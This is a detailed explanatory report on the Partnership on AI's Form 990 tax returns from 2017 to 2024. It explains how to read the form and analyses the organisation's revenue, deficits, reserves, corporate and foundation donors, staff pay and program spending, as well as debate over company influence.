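# The Partnership on AI's finances in its Form 990 tax returns since 2017

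## The Partnership on AI and how to read its tax returns

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a San Francisco nonprofit that brings companies, civil society groups and academics together to work on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced it on 28 September 2016, and Apple joined them soon afterwards. The encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI* names Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as its interim co-chairs. PAI calls its member organisations partners, whether companies or nonprofits. It had 128 partners in 16 countries, according to its annual report for 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2025).

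According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the founding companies (Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft) gave the organization its first funding through multi-year grants. Each company that joins as a partner now makes an annual charitable contribution. The bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit representatives on the board.

PAI became a legal entity in 2017, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has recognised it as tax-exempt since January 2018 under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charitable, educational and scientific bodies. The surest way to search for PAI is by its employer identification number, 32-0518917, because databases shorten its full name (Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society) in different ways. PAI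 is a public charity rather than a private foundation, so it files Form 990, the yearly public return for larger tax-exempt organisations. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists each grant they make and its recipient.

### The parts of the form

Form 990 has twelve numbered parts, followed by lettered schedules. Part I is a one-page summary that shows the current year's figures next to the previous year's, and the later parts and schedules give the details.

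Part VIII breaks down revenue. The first line covers contributions, meaning gifts, grants and dues treated as gifts, and later lines cover service fees, investment income, rent, asset sales and other revenue. Where a payment is reported depends on what the payer gets in return. The Partnership on AI describes its primary corporate funding as general operating support, given without earmarks and not in exchange for goods or services. A company's annual payment therefore goes on the contributions line with foundation grants, and readers can't tell the two apart from Part VIII alone.

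Part IX covers functional expenses. It lists a total for each type of spending, such as salaries, legal fees and travel, and the filer decides how to divide that total among three columns: program services, management and general, and fundraising. In 2020, for example, PAI assigned $2,852,931 of its general salary line to programs and $1,375,078 to management.

Part X is the balance sheet. Subtracting liabilities from assets gives net assets, or reserves when the point is how long an organisation could keep going on them. Net assets have two components, money free for general use and donor-restricted money, which a donor gave for a stated purpose or period. Net assets also link one return to the next:

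closing net assets = opening net assets + revenue − expenses ± other adjustments

Pay appears in Part VII. The filer must name every current director and officer, even those who earn nothing, along with key employees and the five highest-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000. The figures are mainly reportable compensation, which is the pay shown on a person's tax forms, and most benefits appear in a separate column. For anyone whose pay and benefits total more than $150,000, Schedule J lists base salary, bonus, retirement contributions and other benefits separately.

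Schedule A contains the public support test, which the IRS uses to check that a charity does not depend too heavily on a few large donors. The filer adds up all gifts over five years, subtracts the amount by which each donor's gifts exceed 2% of total support (gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities are exempt from this cap), and divides the remainder by total support. The charity passes if the result is at least one third. Schedule O is free text where the filer explains answers given elsewhere on the form, including who reviewed the return, how the board set the top salary, and what changed if the return is an amendment.

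### Why donors' names can be missing

Schedule B lists large donors. Public charities must give the donors' names to the IRS, but federal law lets them remove names and addresses from the copy they show the public, which usually still includes the amounts.

The threshold for listing a contribution is ordinarily $5,000, but a charity that passes the one-third test can use 2% of the year's contributions if that is higher. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 reports contributions of $7,720,140, which makes the higher threshold about $154,400. Its federal Schedule B accordingly lists fourteen contributions of between $300,000 and $1,100,000, without names.

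The same file contains PAI's California state return, which has a second Schedule B attached, marked "California Copy". This schedule names twenty contributors, including six who gave between $10,000 and $150,000, below the federal threshold.

### When a gift counts as revenue

PAI's balance sheet includes money that others have promised but not yet paid, because PAI uses accrual accounting. Under this method, an organisation records income when it earns it or when someone commits to pay it, rather than when the cash arrives. For charities, this mainly affects pledges. If a foundation promises $900,000 in three equal yearly payments with no conditions, the charity normally books the whole sum as revenue in the year of the promise, less a small discount for the later payments. It lists the unpaid part on its balance sheet as a pledge receivable and treats it as donor-restricted until the period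 it is meant for. In the second and third years, the charity spends the money without new revenue to offset it, so it reports deficits even though everything is going to plan. If the promise depends on a condition, such as reaching a milestone, the charity records the revenue only once it has met that condition.

So an organisation that reports a surplus in a year of large pledges, followed by several deficits, has not necessarily overspent. This matters for PAI because it began with multi-year grants. At the end of 2020 it held $700,000 in pledges and grants receivable, twice as much as a year earlier, and another $1,226,383 in accounts receivable.

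Two grants from 2020 show that the rule does not explain every entry. Ford Foundation's grant record, *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*, lists $200,000, approved in December 2020 for the two years to October 2022. The MacArthur Foundation lists $800,000 over two and a half years from 2020. The California copy of PAI's Schedule B lists $100,000 from Ford and $400,000 from MacArthur, half of each grant. If both promises were unconditional, Schedule B should have listed the full amounts. Perhaps the second halves depended on conditions, or perhaps PAI listed the payments it had received instead of the promises, but the grant records do not show which.

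### Where the returns are and when they appear

Nonprofit Explorer, a database run by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, is the easiest place to compare years. Its entry for PAI, *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists revenue, expenses, assets, liabilities and the salaries of named individuals for every year from 2017 to 2024, with links to the underlying documents. The extracted figures leave out the three functional columns and most of the schedules. ProPublica warns that its data may not reflect an amended return, and that duplicate download links can be a sign of one.

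GuideStar, a service of the nonprofit data organisation Candid, hosts PDF copies of returns as charities filed them, such as the 2020 return of the People For the American Way Foundation, an unrelated charity. These copies show which boxes the filer ticked, which helps when two versions of a return differ. PAI keeps copies of its own returns on its funding page, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). PAI's copies are the most complete, and the 2020 file includes the state forms.

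The returns become public late. A charity whose year ends in December has until 15 May to file and can extend the deadline by six months. In 2025 the extended deadline fell on a Saturday and moved to Monday 17 November, which is the date on PAI's 2024 return. PAI posted its copy in March 2026, more than fourteen months after the year ended. On 9 June 2026 the latest year in ProPublica's listing was still 2024. With the same extension, the 2025 return was due on 16 November 2026, so the IRS may already have it, but no public copy has been found.

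The delay is even longer for a gift made early in a year. On 12 May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund. That money belongs in the 2026 return. If PAI keeps to its recent timetable, it will sign that return in November 2027 and post it in the spring of 2028.

### Two versions of the 2020 return

For 2020, PAI's posted return and ProPublica's data show the same total revenue to the dollar but classify it differently, so the amount of income counted as gifts depends on which copy you use.

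| 2020 | Return posted by Partnership on AI | Data from ProPublica |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $7,720,140 | $7,720,140 |
| Contributions | $7,720,140 | $7,297,270 |
| Rent | none | $416,382 |
| Investment income | none | $6,488 |
| Pay of officers and key employees | $864,871 | $0 |
| Other salaries and wages | $4,228,009 | $5,092,880 |
| Total expenses | $8,483,592 | $8,483,594 |
| Net assets at year end | $12,019,911 | $12,019,909 |

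ProPublica's version of the revenue is more believable. The best evidence is Schedule A of PAI's own posted return, which counts only $7,294,451 as gifts and puts the other $425,689 under "other income", within $2,819 of ProPublica's split. The California list of contributors also supports ProPublica's version. Its twenty amounts add up to $7,520,728, more than ProPublica's figure for all contributions, so some of that money was probably rent. One entry, $50,400 from a company called Populus Technologies, has PAI's own street address and suite number (though with a Palo Alto postcode), which would fit a subtenant better than a donor.

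The classification also affects how many donors Schedule B has to list. With contributions of $7,297,270, the 2% threshold would drop to about $145,900, and a $150,000 gift that the posted return did not have to list would have been a fifteenth entry.

Total pay is $5,092,880 in both versions. The posted return puts the salaries of five named staff on the line for officers and key employees, while the other version leaves that line empty and puts all salaries under other salaries. Comparing ProPublica's "executive compensation" across the years would therefore suggest that PAI paid its executives nothing in 2020, although the same entry lists the executive director's salary further down. The posted return names no directors in Part VII, where the form requires them, and ProPublica's list has eleven board members but includes the chief of staff twice.

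The posted copy has other faults. Schedule O contains the sentence "No review was or will be conducted" but, a few lines later, states that management reviewed the return and the board received it before filing. Program spending is $5,341,619 in Part III and $5,334,186 in Part IX. The public support figure of 94.49% in Schedule A is not a usable measure of how broad PAI's support was, because PAI filled in only one of the five years and subtracted nothing for large donors, even though Schedule B in the same file lists fourteen contributions above the 2% threshold.

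It is unclear whether either version is an amendment and, if so, which one. An amended return should have a box ticked on its first page and an explanation in Schedule O. The posted return's Schedule O has no such explanation, and the tidier revenue lines in ProPublica's data look like a correction. Both suggest that ProPublica has the later version, but less strongly because ProPublica warns that its data can miss amendments.

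PAI's closing net assets for 2020 are $12,019,909 in ProPublica's data and $12,019,911 in the posted copy. In ProPublica's data, each year's closing net assets from 2018 to 2024 exactly equal the previous year's plus the surplus or minus the deficit, and the 2021 figure follows from $12,019,909. PAI's later returns therefore appear to build on the version in ProPublica's data, whichever version came first, which makes it the better source for the 2020 revenue split. The posted copy is still needed for the functional columns and the schedules.

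## Income, spending and reserves year by year

Between 2017 and 2024 PAI took in $59.6 million and spent $52.4 million. The table uses ProPublica's data. Its last column shows how many months the reserves, measured as year-end net assets, would have lasted at that year's rate of spending.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end | Reserves in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
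| 2017 | $7,453,964 | $828,215 | $6,625,749 | $6,625,749 | 96.0 |
| 2018 | $10,248,956 | $2,988,025 | $7,260,931 | $13,886,680 | 55.8 |
| 2019 | $6,144,178 | $7,247,495 | −$1,103,317 | $12,783,363 | 21.2 |
| 2020 | $7,720,140 | $8,483,594 | −$763,454 | $12,019,909 | 17.0 |
| 2021 | $6,018,330 | $8,477,867 | −$2,459,537 | $9,560,372 | 13.5 |
| 2022 | $6,581,231 | $8,001,974 | −$1,420,743 | $8,139,629 | 12.2 |
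| 2023 | $6,455,261 | $8,001,683 | −$1,546,422 | $6,593,207 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | $9,023,889 | $8,372,133 | $651,756 | $7,244,963 | 10.4 |
| Total | $59,645,949 | $52,400,986 | $7,244,963 | | |

PAI built up $13,886,680 in 2017 and 2018, used $7,293,473 of it over the next five years, and added back $651,756 in 2024.

PAI began 2017 with no net assets, and its revenue minus its expenses over the eight years matches its net assets at the end of 2024 to the dollar. Schedule D of the 2024 return, which compares the return with PAI's audited accounts, shows the same revenue and expenses in both.

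### The surpluses of 2017 and 2018

In its first two years PAI received $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million, or about 22% of it. It was still very small, and the 2017 data list pay for only one person, executive director Terah Lyons, who earned $33,989.

The founders' multi-year grants could also explain the surpluses. If the companies attached no conditions, PAI would have recorded several years of their money as income in 2017 or 2018, so part of the early surplus would be money meant for later years.

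If this happened on a large scale, revenue should have dropped once the promises were recorded, and it did, from $10.2 million in 2018 to $6.1 million in 2019. Revenue averaged $8.9 million a year in the first two years and $6.6 million a year from 2019 to 2023. At the later average, PAI would have received about $4.5 million less over the first two years but still ended 2018 with $9.4 million. On this rough comparison, low spending explains about two-thirds of the early surplus and unusually high income explains the rest. The real effect of the founders' grants could be larger, because new donors or renewed grants after 2018 may have hidden some of the drop.

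Donations that were promised but not yet paid should also appear on the balance sheet. At the end of 2019, according to the opening column of its 2020 return, the Partnership on AI (PAI) had $10,403,126 in cash and $329,861 in savings, together 78% of its assets. It also had $350,315 in pledges and grants receivable and $2,251,932 in accounts receivable. Donor-restricted money was $951,932, or 7% of net assets. Even if all the receivables were unpaid promises from donors, PAI had by then collected about $21.2 million of the $23.8 million it had reported as revenue over three years.

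By the end of 2019, the reserves were mostly money in the bank. The founders' grants could have led to this in several ways. The companies may have promised three yearly payments in 2017 and made the last one by 2019, which would have cleared their pledges from the balance sheet. They may instead have paid several years in advance, or given a new sum each year that was more than PAI, as a small organization, could spend. The pledge lines for 2017 and 2018 could show which of these happened, but ProPublica's extracted data include only total assets for those years ($6,721,283 and $14,118,404).

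Besides the founders, PAI's early donors included Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Partnership on AI*, lists $1,000,000 from Luminate in 2018 and $500,000 in 2020. The 2018 gift would be about a tenth of that year's revenue if PAI recorded all of it in 2018.

### Five years of deficits

Spending more than doubled in 2019, mostly because PAI hired staff, and reached $8.5 million in 2020. It then stayed between $8.0 million and $8.5 million a year through 2024. Revenue was lower than spending in every year from 2019 to 2023. Over those five years, revenue covered 82% of spending, and PAI paid the rest from its reserves, an average of nearly $1.5 million a year.

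The 2020 deficit was the smallest, and PAI's cash rose by $318,615 that year. Accounts receivable fell by about $1.03 million, which suggests that payers settled earlier commitments, and PAI's liabilities grew by $417,163.

In 2021 the deficit more than tripled. Spending was within $6,000 of the previous year's, but revenue fell by $1.7 million. Lower contributions accounted for $1.26 million of the fall. Most of the rest was lost rental income, which was $416,382 in 2020 and zero in 2021, according to ProPublica's data. In 2022 PAI cut its spending by about 6% and its revenue partly recovered, so the deficit shrank to $1.42 million. In 2023 spending was within $291 of the 2022 total, but revenue fell by about $126,000 and the deficit widened again.

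Old pledges cannot explain most of these later losses, because PAI had too little left to collect. Its receivables of all kinds were only $1.9 million at the end of 2020, and its deficits over the next three years totaled $5.4 million. PAI covered most of those deficits from cash. It had $10,721,741 in cash at the end of 2020, and its largest asset at the end of 2023, almost certainly cash, was $6,172,217.

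It is harder to tell whether PAI intended to spend its reserves this way. Its governance page describes the founders' grants and the annual contributions that companies now make, but gives no target for reserves and no plan for using the early money. Its two latest annual reports, the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the one for 2025, break down revenue and expenses only by percentage. None of the three documents mentions the deficits.

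The deficits of 2019 and 2020 look planned. A new organisation with $13.9 million and very few staff had little reason to balance its budget in 2019, and the two deficits together used only 13% of the reserves. The 2021 deficit seems less deliberate, because it came from lost income and PAI cut its spending the following year. The change from multi-year grants to annual contributions may partly explain the shortfall, since contributions from all donors stayed below $8 million each year from 2019 to 2023.

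PAI may still have drawn on its reserves deliberately in the later years. A board with a year's spending in reserve can reasonably choose to keep its staff through a period of weak fundraising, and PAI's almost identical spending in 2022 and 2023 would fit that choice. Its budgets or board minutes could show what it expected, but organizations don't report planned income or spending on Form 990.

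### How long the reserves would last

Reserves fell from 21 months of spending at the end of 2019 to just under 10 at the end of 2023, then rose slightly in 2024. The figures for 2017 and 2018 are much higher but mean little, because PAI was spending so little at the time.

Reserves counted in months show how long an organization could last if all its income stopped at once. PAI still raised $6.5 million in 2023, so its position was less precarious than that measure suggests. If it had kept losing money at that year's rate, its net assets would have lasted a little over four years.

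PAI could not use the donor-restricted part of its net assets for general costs. The 2020 and 2024 returns show the size of this part at four year-ends, because each lists an opening and a closing balance.

| Year end | Unrestricted | Donor-restricted | Unrestricted money in months of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $11,831,431 | $951,932 | 19.6 |
| 2020 | $10,743,945 | $1,275,966 | 15.2 |
| 2023 | $5,588,207 | $1,005,000 | 8.4 |
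| 2024 | $7,244,963 | $0 | 10.4 |

Donor-restricted money was a small part of PAI's reserves at each date, though its share grew from 7% in 2019 to 15% in 2023 as unrestricted money shrank. Unrestricted money fell by almost half, or $5.2 million, between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023. At that low point, it would have covered about eight months of spending, somewhat less than total reserves would have covered.

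### The 2024 surplus

PAI returned to surplus in 2024 because contributions rose by 43%, from $5,861,650 to $8,378,072. The increase of $2,516,422 accounted for 98% of the growth in revenue. Rent and miscellaneous income rose a little, investment income fell, and service fees fell from $50,000 in 2023 to zero. Spending rose by $370,450.

If contributions had stayed at their 2023 level and nothing else had changed, PAI would have lost about $1.86 million in 2024, more than in any year except 2021. Given its 2024 spending and other income, it needed about $7.7 million in contributions to break even, a level it had reached only once before, in 2018.

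PAI's unrestricted funds grew by $1,656,756 in 2024, more than its surplus, because the $1,005,000 that was donor-restricted at the start of the year was no longer restricted at the end. Restrictions end when a charity spends the money on the agreed purpose or when the agreed period arrives. PAI entered 2025 with more money it could use freely but none set aside by donors for specific work, so it had to pay for such work from new grants or its general funds.

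The surplus also seems to have included cash, not only new pledges. The largest asset on the balance sheet, again almost certainly cash, grew by about $960,000 to $7,132,088. But the surplus replaced only 9% of what PAI had lost over the previous five years, and net assets at the end of 2024 were just over half their 2018 peak.

It is unclear whether the recovery continued in 2025, because PAI's annual report for that year doesn't give total revenue in dollars. Companies provided 80% of revenue in 2024 and 53% in 2025, according to the annual reports. If companies gave about $7.2 million in 2025, as they had in 2024, total revenue would have risen to about $13.6 million. If total revenue stayed at $9.0 million, company funding would have fallen to about $4.8 million.

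## Who pays: companies, foundations and tenants

Contributions made up 96% of PAI's revenue between 2017 and 2024, and rent from tenants another 3%. The table shows the sources by year, using data from ProPublica.

| Year | Contributions | Rent | Service fees | Investment and other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7,453,964 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2018 | $10,248,078 | $0 | $0 | $878 |
| 2019 | $6,144,178 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
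| 2020 | $7,297,270 | $416,382 | $0 | $6,488 |
| 2021 | $6,034,649 | $0 | $0 | −$16,319 |
| 2022 | $5,755,000 | $432,608 | $350,000 | $43,623 |
| 2023 | $5,861,650 | $462,565 | $50,000 | $81,046 |
| 2024 | $8,378,072 | $523,230 | $0 | $122,587 |
| Total | $57,172,861 | $1,834,785 | $400,000 | $238,303 |

The 2019 figure for contributions may include other income. PAI reported no interest income that year despite holding more than $10 million in cash and savings, and it listed rent and interest under contributions in its posted return for 2020.

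### What companies give

The Partnership on AI does not state on its governance page how large the founders' multi-year grants or partners' yearly contributions are. The best public evidence is the California copy of Schedule B in the 2020 return, which names the donors.

| Company | Amount listed for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | $1,100,000 |
| Google | $771,939 |
| DeepMind | $578,375 |
| Amazon | $500,014 |
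| IBM and Microsoft | $500,000 each |
| Adobe, Intel, PayPal, Samsung, SB Group US (part of SoftBank) and Sony | $400,000 each |
| Health Catalyst | $100,000 |
| Accenture | $60,000 |
| Total | $6,510,328 |

The table leaves out Populus Technologies, the probable subtenant. The total is approximate because the amounts listed for companies and foundations add up to about $176,000 more than the gifts PAI reported on Schedule A.

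Six companies outside the founding group each gave exactly $400,000, which looks like a standard rate for large companies, although Accenture is very large and gave $60,000. The founders gave $3,950,328, or 61% of the money from companies. Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, together gave more than Facebook. Apple was also a founding funder but is not on the list. It may have skipped 2020, or PAI may have recorded its money in an earlier year.

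Companies gave 87% of the money on the 2020 list, again excluding Populus. According to PAI's annual reports, companies provided 80% of revenue in 2024 and 53% in 2025, when philanthropy provided the other 47%. The 2020 percentage leaves out rent and other income, so it is not strictly comparable with the later ones.

### The contribution lines on the return

Part VIII of Form 990 has separate lines for federated campaigns (joint appeals such as United Way), membership dues, fundraising events, related organisations, government grants and all other gifts. PAI reported $5,000,000 and $3,378,072 on two of these lines in 2024, and $4,784,451, $1,150,000 and $1,785,689 on three of them in 2020. The searchable text of both PDFs separates these amounts from their labels, but the page images show which line each amount is on.

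The labels on the revenue lines do not separate company money from foundation money. If the companies' 80% share in 2024 applies to total revenue, they provided about $7.2 million that year, far more than either line. The $6.5 million they provided in 2020 was also more than any single line. PAI must therefore have reported company money on at least two lines in both years, so "membership dues" cannot include all of it.

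For 2020, PAI probably included the rent and other income that it reported as contributions in the $1,785,689 line. Subtracting the $425,689 that it called "other income" on Schedule A from that line leaves exactly $1,360,000, while subtracting it from either of the other lines leaves no round number.

### Foundation grants

Five foundations appear on the 2020 California list, with a combined $960,000: MacArthur ($400,000), Luminate ($300,000), Alfred P. Sloan ($150,000), Ford ($100,000) and Knight ($10,000). For later years, the main source is the foundations' own Forms 990-PF. Granted AI, a grant-search website, compiles these forms and lists payments to PAI from four foundations. The table below combines its data with the 2020 list and counts identical entries for the same year only once.

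| Foundation | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | $400,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 | none found | $250,000 |
| Ford | $100,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 | $525,000 | $125,000 |
| Knight | $10,000 | none found | $200,000 | $200,000 | none found |
| Annie E. Casey | none found | none found | none found | $10,000 | $250,000 |

MacArthur funded PAI's general operations. Ford's smaller payments supported PAI's AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative, which aims to give workers a say in how AI develops. Knight paid for work on ethical standards for AI in journalism, including in local newsrooms.

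Readers can easily count these grants twice, because a foundation may announce a multi-year grant as one sum and then report each payment separately on its Form 990-PF. MacArthur's $800,000 grant from 2020 matches its two payments of $400,000, and Ford's $200,000 grant from 2020 matches its two payments of $100,000. PAI's 2020 Schedule B also has entries for half of each grant, which is consistent with these payments.

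The Ford Foundation lists a single grant of $550,000 for PAI's work on openness and transparency in AI, with $400,000 approved in August 2023 and $150,000 added in July 2025. The $400,000 is already in the table, as part of the $525,000 for 2023.

The $4 million total on Granted AI's page is probably too high. It matches the sum of every row, including three identical rows for a $400,000 MacArthur payment in 2021. Without the repeated rows, the sum is about $2.8 million, or 8.5% of PAI's contributions from 2020 to 2024. Foundations probably gave more than that, because some of the repeated rows could be separate payments and the page leaves out other funders such as Luminate and Sloan.

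The annual report for 2024 also suggests that the table is missing some foundations. If companies provided 80% of that year's revenue, about $1.2 million of contributions came from elsewhere, almost twice the $625,000 in the table. If the 80% refers to contributions alone, nearly $1.7 million came from elsewhere. Timing could explain part of the gap, because PAI reports grants when they are promised, while foundations report them when they are paid.

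Philanthropic funding almost certainly grew in 2025, when it made up 47% of PAI's revenue. If total revenue had stayed at its 2024 level, that share would have been $4.2 million, up from $1.7 million in 2024. Total revenue would have had to fall below $4 million for philanthropic funding not to grow. The known grants, $750,000 from MacArthur in 2025 and $150,000 from Ford, explain only part of the increase. If PAI recorded several years of a new grant at once, the 2025 figure would overstate philanthropy's share in a normal year.

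### What the public support test shows about large donors

The public support test roughly measures how much PAI depends on large donors, without naming them. The test in the 2024 return covers 2020 through 2024. PAI reported total support of $35,043,668 for those years, of which $33,346,641 was contributions and the rest was mostly rent and interest.

Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support, or $700,873 over the five years. A company giving about $140,000 a year would just reach this cap. One giving $400,000 a year would pass it in the second year. Gifts above the cap came to $14,988,559, so the calculation is:

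public support = $33,346,641 − $14,988,559 = $18,358,082

public support percentage = $18,358,082 ÷ $35,043,668 = 52.39%

PAI needed 33⅓%, so it passed comfortably. Its public support could have been about $6.7 million lower before it failed.

The excess alone was 45% of all contributions. The large donors gave more than that, because the first $700,873 from each of them counts as public support. If *n* donors exceeded the cap, their combined gifts were:

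$14,988,559 + ($700,873 × *n*)

The return does not give *n*, but the formula shows what different numbers would mean.

| Donors above the cap | Their combined gifts | Share of all contributions | Average gift per donor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $18.5 million | 55% | $740,000 |
| 10 | $22.0 million | 66% | $440,000 |
| 15 | $25.5 million | 76% | $340,000 |
| 20 | $29.0 million | 87% | $290,000 |

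There were at most 26 such donors, because gifts from any more would exceed everything PAI received. A number between 10 and 15 is plausible, since twelve companies on the 2020 list gave at least $400,000 that year. If so, two-thirds to three-quarters of PAI's contributions came from 15 or fewer donors.

The public support percentage rose slightly from 50.41% the year before. Applying 50.41% to the annual figures for 2019 to 2023 gives an excess over the cap of about $14.9 million, almost the same as in the later period. Nearly all of the $2.2 million growth in five-year contributions therefore counted as public support. Smaller donors may have given more, but part of the change is automatic because the cap rises with total support.

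The public support test exempts governments and publicly supported charities from its cap, so PAI could depend heavily on one of them without its percentage falling. The test also treats companies and private foundations alike, and its five-year total doesn't show whether a large donor has since stopped giving.

The inputs also contain small errors. The 2024 schedule omits the $416,382 of rent from 2020, and its contributions for 2022 are $20,000 higher than in ProPublica's data. Correcting both would change the result by less than one percentage point.

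A tax footnote in the same return describes PAI as a charity under section 509(a)(2). This is harder to reconcile with the test described here, which PAI completed. Section 509(a)(2) has a different test that excludes gifts from major donors entirely, and PAI left it blank.

### Tenants and other income

PAI has earned rent in every year since 2020 except 2021. Its rental income reached $523,230 in 2024, or 82% of what it paid its own landlord for office rent, utilities and cleaning. PAI also listed $111,155 in security deposits as a liability, which suggests that it sublets part of its office and will have to return the money when tenants leave. The returns do not name the tenants.

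PAI receives much less from rent than from contributions, but rent matters to its yearly result. Without it, the 2024 surplus would have been $128,526 instead of $651,756, assuming PAI's costs stayed the same.

PAI reported service fees of $350,000 in 2022, $50,000 in 2023 and none in other years. Interest and other investment income peaked at $72,395 in 2023. Miscellaneous income was $63,879 in 2024. In 2021, a loss of $41,201 on asset sales made the "investment and other" column negative.

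The federal government may also have given PAI money. At the end of 2020 PAI owed $537,495 under the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to employers during the pandemic and forgave loans spent mainly on wages. Charities report a forgiven loan as a government contribution. If the government forgave PAI's loan in 2021, the loan would make up about 9% of that year's contributions, and gifts from other donors would have fallen more sharply than total contributions did.

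### The dispute over company influence

Companies provide most of PAI's money and sit on its board, which raises the concern that they could steer its work or soften its recommendations. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society had a shrinking role there and that it had not seen PAI change the attitudes of its member companies. It objected mainly to these problems rather than to particular payments. It also favoured outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance.

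To guard against undue influence, PAI takes its primary corporate funding without earmarks and divides board seats equally between companies and nonprofits. Google and DeepMind share one seat. Directors approve the overall research strategy, but PAI does not let them decide the findings or recommendations of individual projects.

The returns can be used to partly check PAI's claim that companies attach no conditions to their money. If that is true, donor-restricted money should come mainly from foundations. At the end of 2020 PAI held $1,275,966 in restricted funds, more than the $960,000 that foundations gave that year. This does not contradict the claim, because the balance could include older foundation grants or company pledges for future years, which also count as restricted. The restricted balance was zero at the end of 2024, which is consistent with the claim, but PAI could also have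 received earmarked gifts and already spent them.

PAI's promise covers only "primary" corporate funding. The service fees from 2022 and 2023 are not covered, because a service fee is payment for something in return. ProPublica's data do not identify the payers, who could be companies, foundations or public bodies.

The 2024 return reports 19 voting directors, 17 of them independent. On Form 990, "independent" means that a director has no significant pay from the charity or business dealings with it. An employee of a major donor can qualify, so the figure is a poor measure of company influence. The form also leaves out directors' employers, so readers need other sources to check the balance between companies and nonprofits.

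Foundations that fund the Partnership have also had board seats. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation was vice chair from 2017 to 2023, alongside Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair, and Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation was a director in 2024. Funders have therefore sat on both sides of the board's equal split between companies and nonprofits.

Companies can also gain influence from gifts that aren't earmarked, because they decide each year whether to give again. Facebook's $1.1 million was about 15% of the gifts on the 2020 list, and losing a gift of that size would have turned the 2024 surplus into a deficit of about $450,000. But no single company paid for most of PAI's work in 2020, and PAI's reserves could have covered such a loss for several years. The figures give more support to the concern that PAI depends on companies as a group than to the concern that any one company could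 control it.

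## What the money buys and what staff are paid

The Partnership on AI (PAI) spends most of its money on its own staff. Pay, benefits and payroll taxes came to $5,813,258 in 2024, or 69% of the $8,372,133 it spent that year, according to its tax return. Everything else cost $2,558,875. The table compares these figures with those in its posted 2020 return.

| | 2020 | Share | 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
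| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $5,709,565 | 67% | $5,813,258 | 69% |
| Consulting and contract services | $537,584 | 6% | $1,176,951 | 14% |
| Office space | $1,013,023 | 12% | $621,112 | 7% |
| Grants to other organisations | $222,869 | 3% | $0 | 0% |
| All other costs | $1,000,551 | 12% | $760,812 | 9% |
| Total | $8,483,592 | | $8,372,133 | |

The categories of two 2024 amounts are inferred. A charity must explain its "other fees for services" in Schedule O if they exceed 10% of its spending. PAI did so, and $1,176,951 is the only non-staff amount above that threshold. The $621,112 appears to be rent, because it is the only amount close to what PAI paid its landlord.

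Office costs fell by about 39% between the two years, while consulting and contract services more than doubled. The consulting comparison is rough, because PAI may have classified some fees differently in 2020. Schedule O for that year lists $475,686 in professional fees, which doesn't match any line in Part IX.

PAI listed two contractors that received more than $100,000 in 2024. Its landlord, VBG Special Situations Fund LLC, received $637,513 for rent, utilities and cleaning, though rent from PAI's own tenants offset most of that. RSM US LLP, an accounting firm, received $128,438. If the list is complete, PAI spread its contract spending over at least twelve suppliers. One of them was probably the unnamed outside firm that, according to Schedule O, PAI hired to oversee its budgeting, finances and daily operations that year.

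### Employee numbers

PAI had 38 employees in 2020 and 28 in 2024. These figures include everyone who received a US wage form for the year, even people who left in January, so they are probably higher than the number at work on any given day.

Staff costs per employee rose from about $150,000 to $208,000, but the 2024 average is probably too high. The return lists 18 employees, who all earned more than $140,000 and whose pay and benefits total $3,458,204. PAI's two salary lines add up to $5,316,530, which leaves about $1.86 million for the other ten employees, or $186,000 each. But PAI reported that only 17 people earned more than $100,000, one fewer than the return lists. The salary lines therefore seem to include something besides these 28 people's pay, possibly payroll taxes or the cost of staff abroad whom another company employs on PAI's behalf.

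### Grants to other organisations

PAI made $127,500 in grants in 2019 and $222,869 in 2020, but none in 2023 or 2024. ProPublica's data leave out the grants line, so they do not show whether PAI made any in 2021 or 2022.

More than half of the 2020 money, $125,551, went to Carnegie Mellon University for a research fellowship. The University of Cambridge received $15,168 for another fellowship. First Draft News, a nonprofit that worked against misinformation, received a $20,000 honorarium for taking part in PAI's work. WITNESS, a human rights group, and the American Psychological Association each received $12,500 in sponsorship connected with co-chairs. PAI also gave Black in AI, Open Imagery Network and an event organiser in Uruguay between $10,000 and $12,000 each for workshops and events. PAI did not itemise the remaining $5,150.

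### How much goes to programs

PAI assigned $6,385,283 of its 2024 spending, or 76%, to programs and $1,986,850 to management. These add up to its total expenses, so PAI reported no fundraising costs.

That zero is hard to believe. PAI raised $8.4 million in contributions that year and paid its managing director of partnership development, Mindy Frisbee, $169,702. *Principles to Practice* (2024), PAI's annual report for that year, lists 6% of expenses under "partnership development", which would be about $500,000. PAI did report $55,000 in professional fundraising fees in 2022, the only year with an amount on that line in ProPublica's data.

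For the following year, Partnership on AI (2025) reported 79% for programs, 13% for administration and 8% for fundraising.

| Source | Programs | Management or administration | Fundraising or partnership development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 return | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| 2024 return | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| 2024 annual report | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| 2025 annual report | 79% | 13% | 8% |

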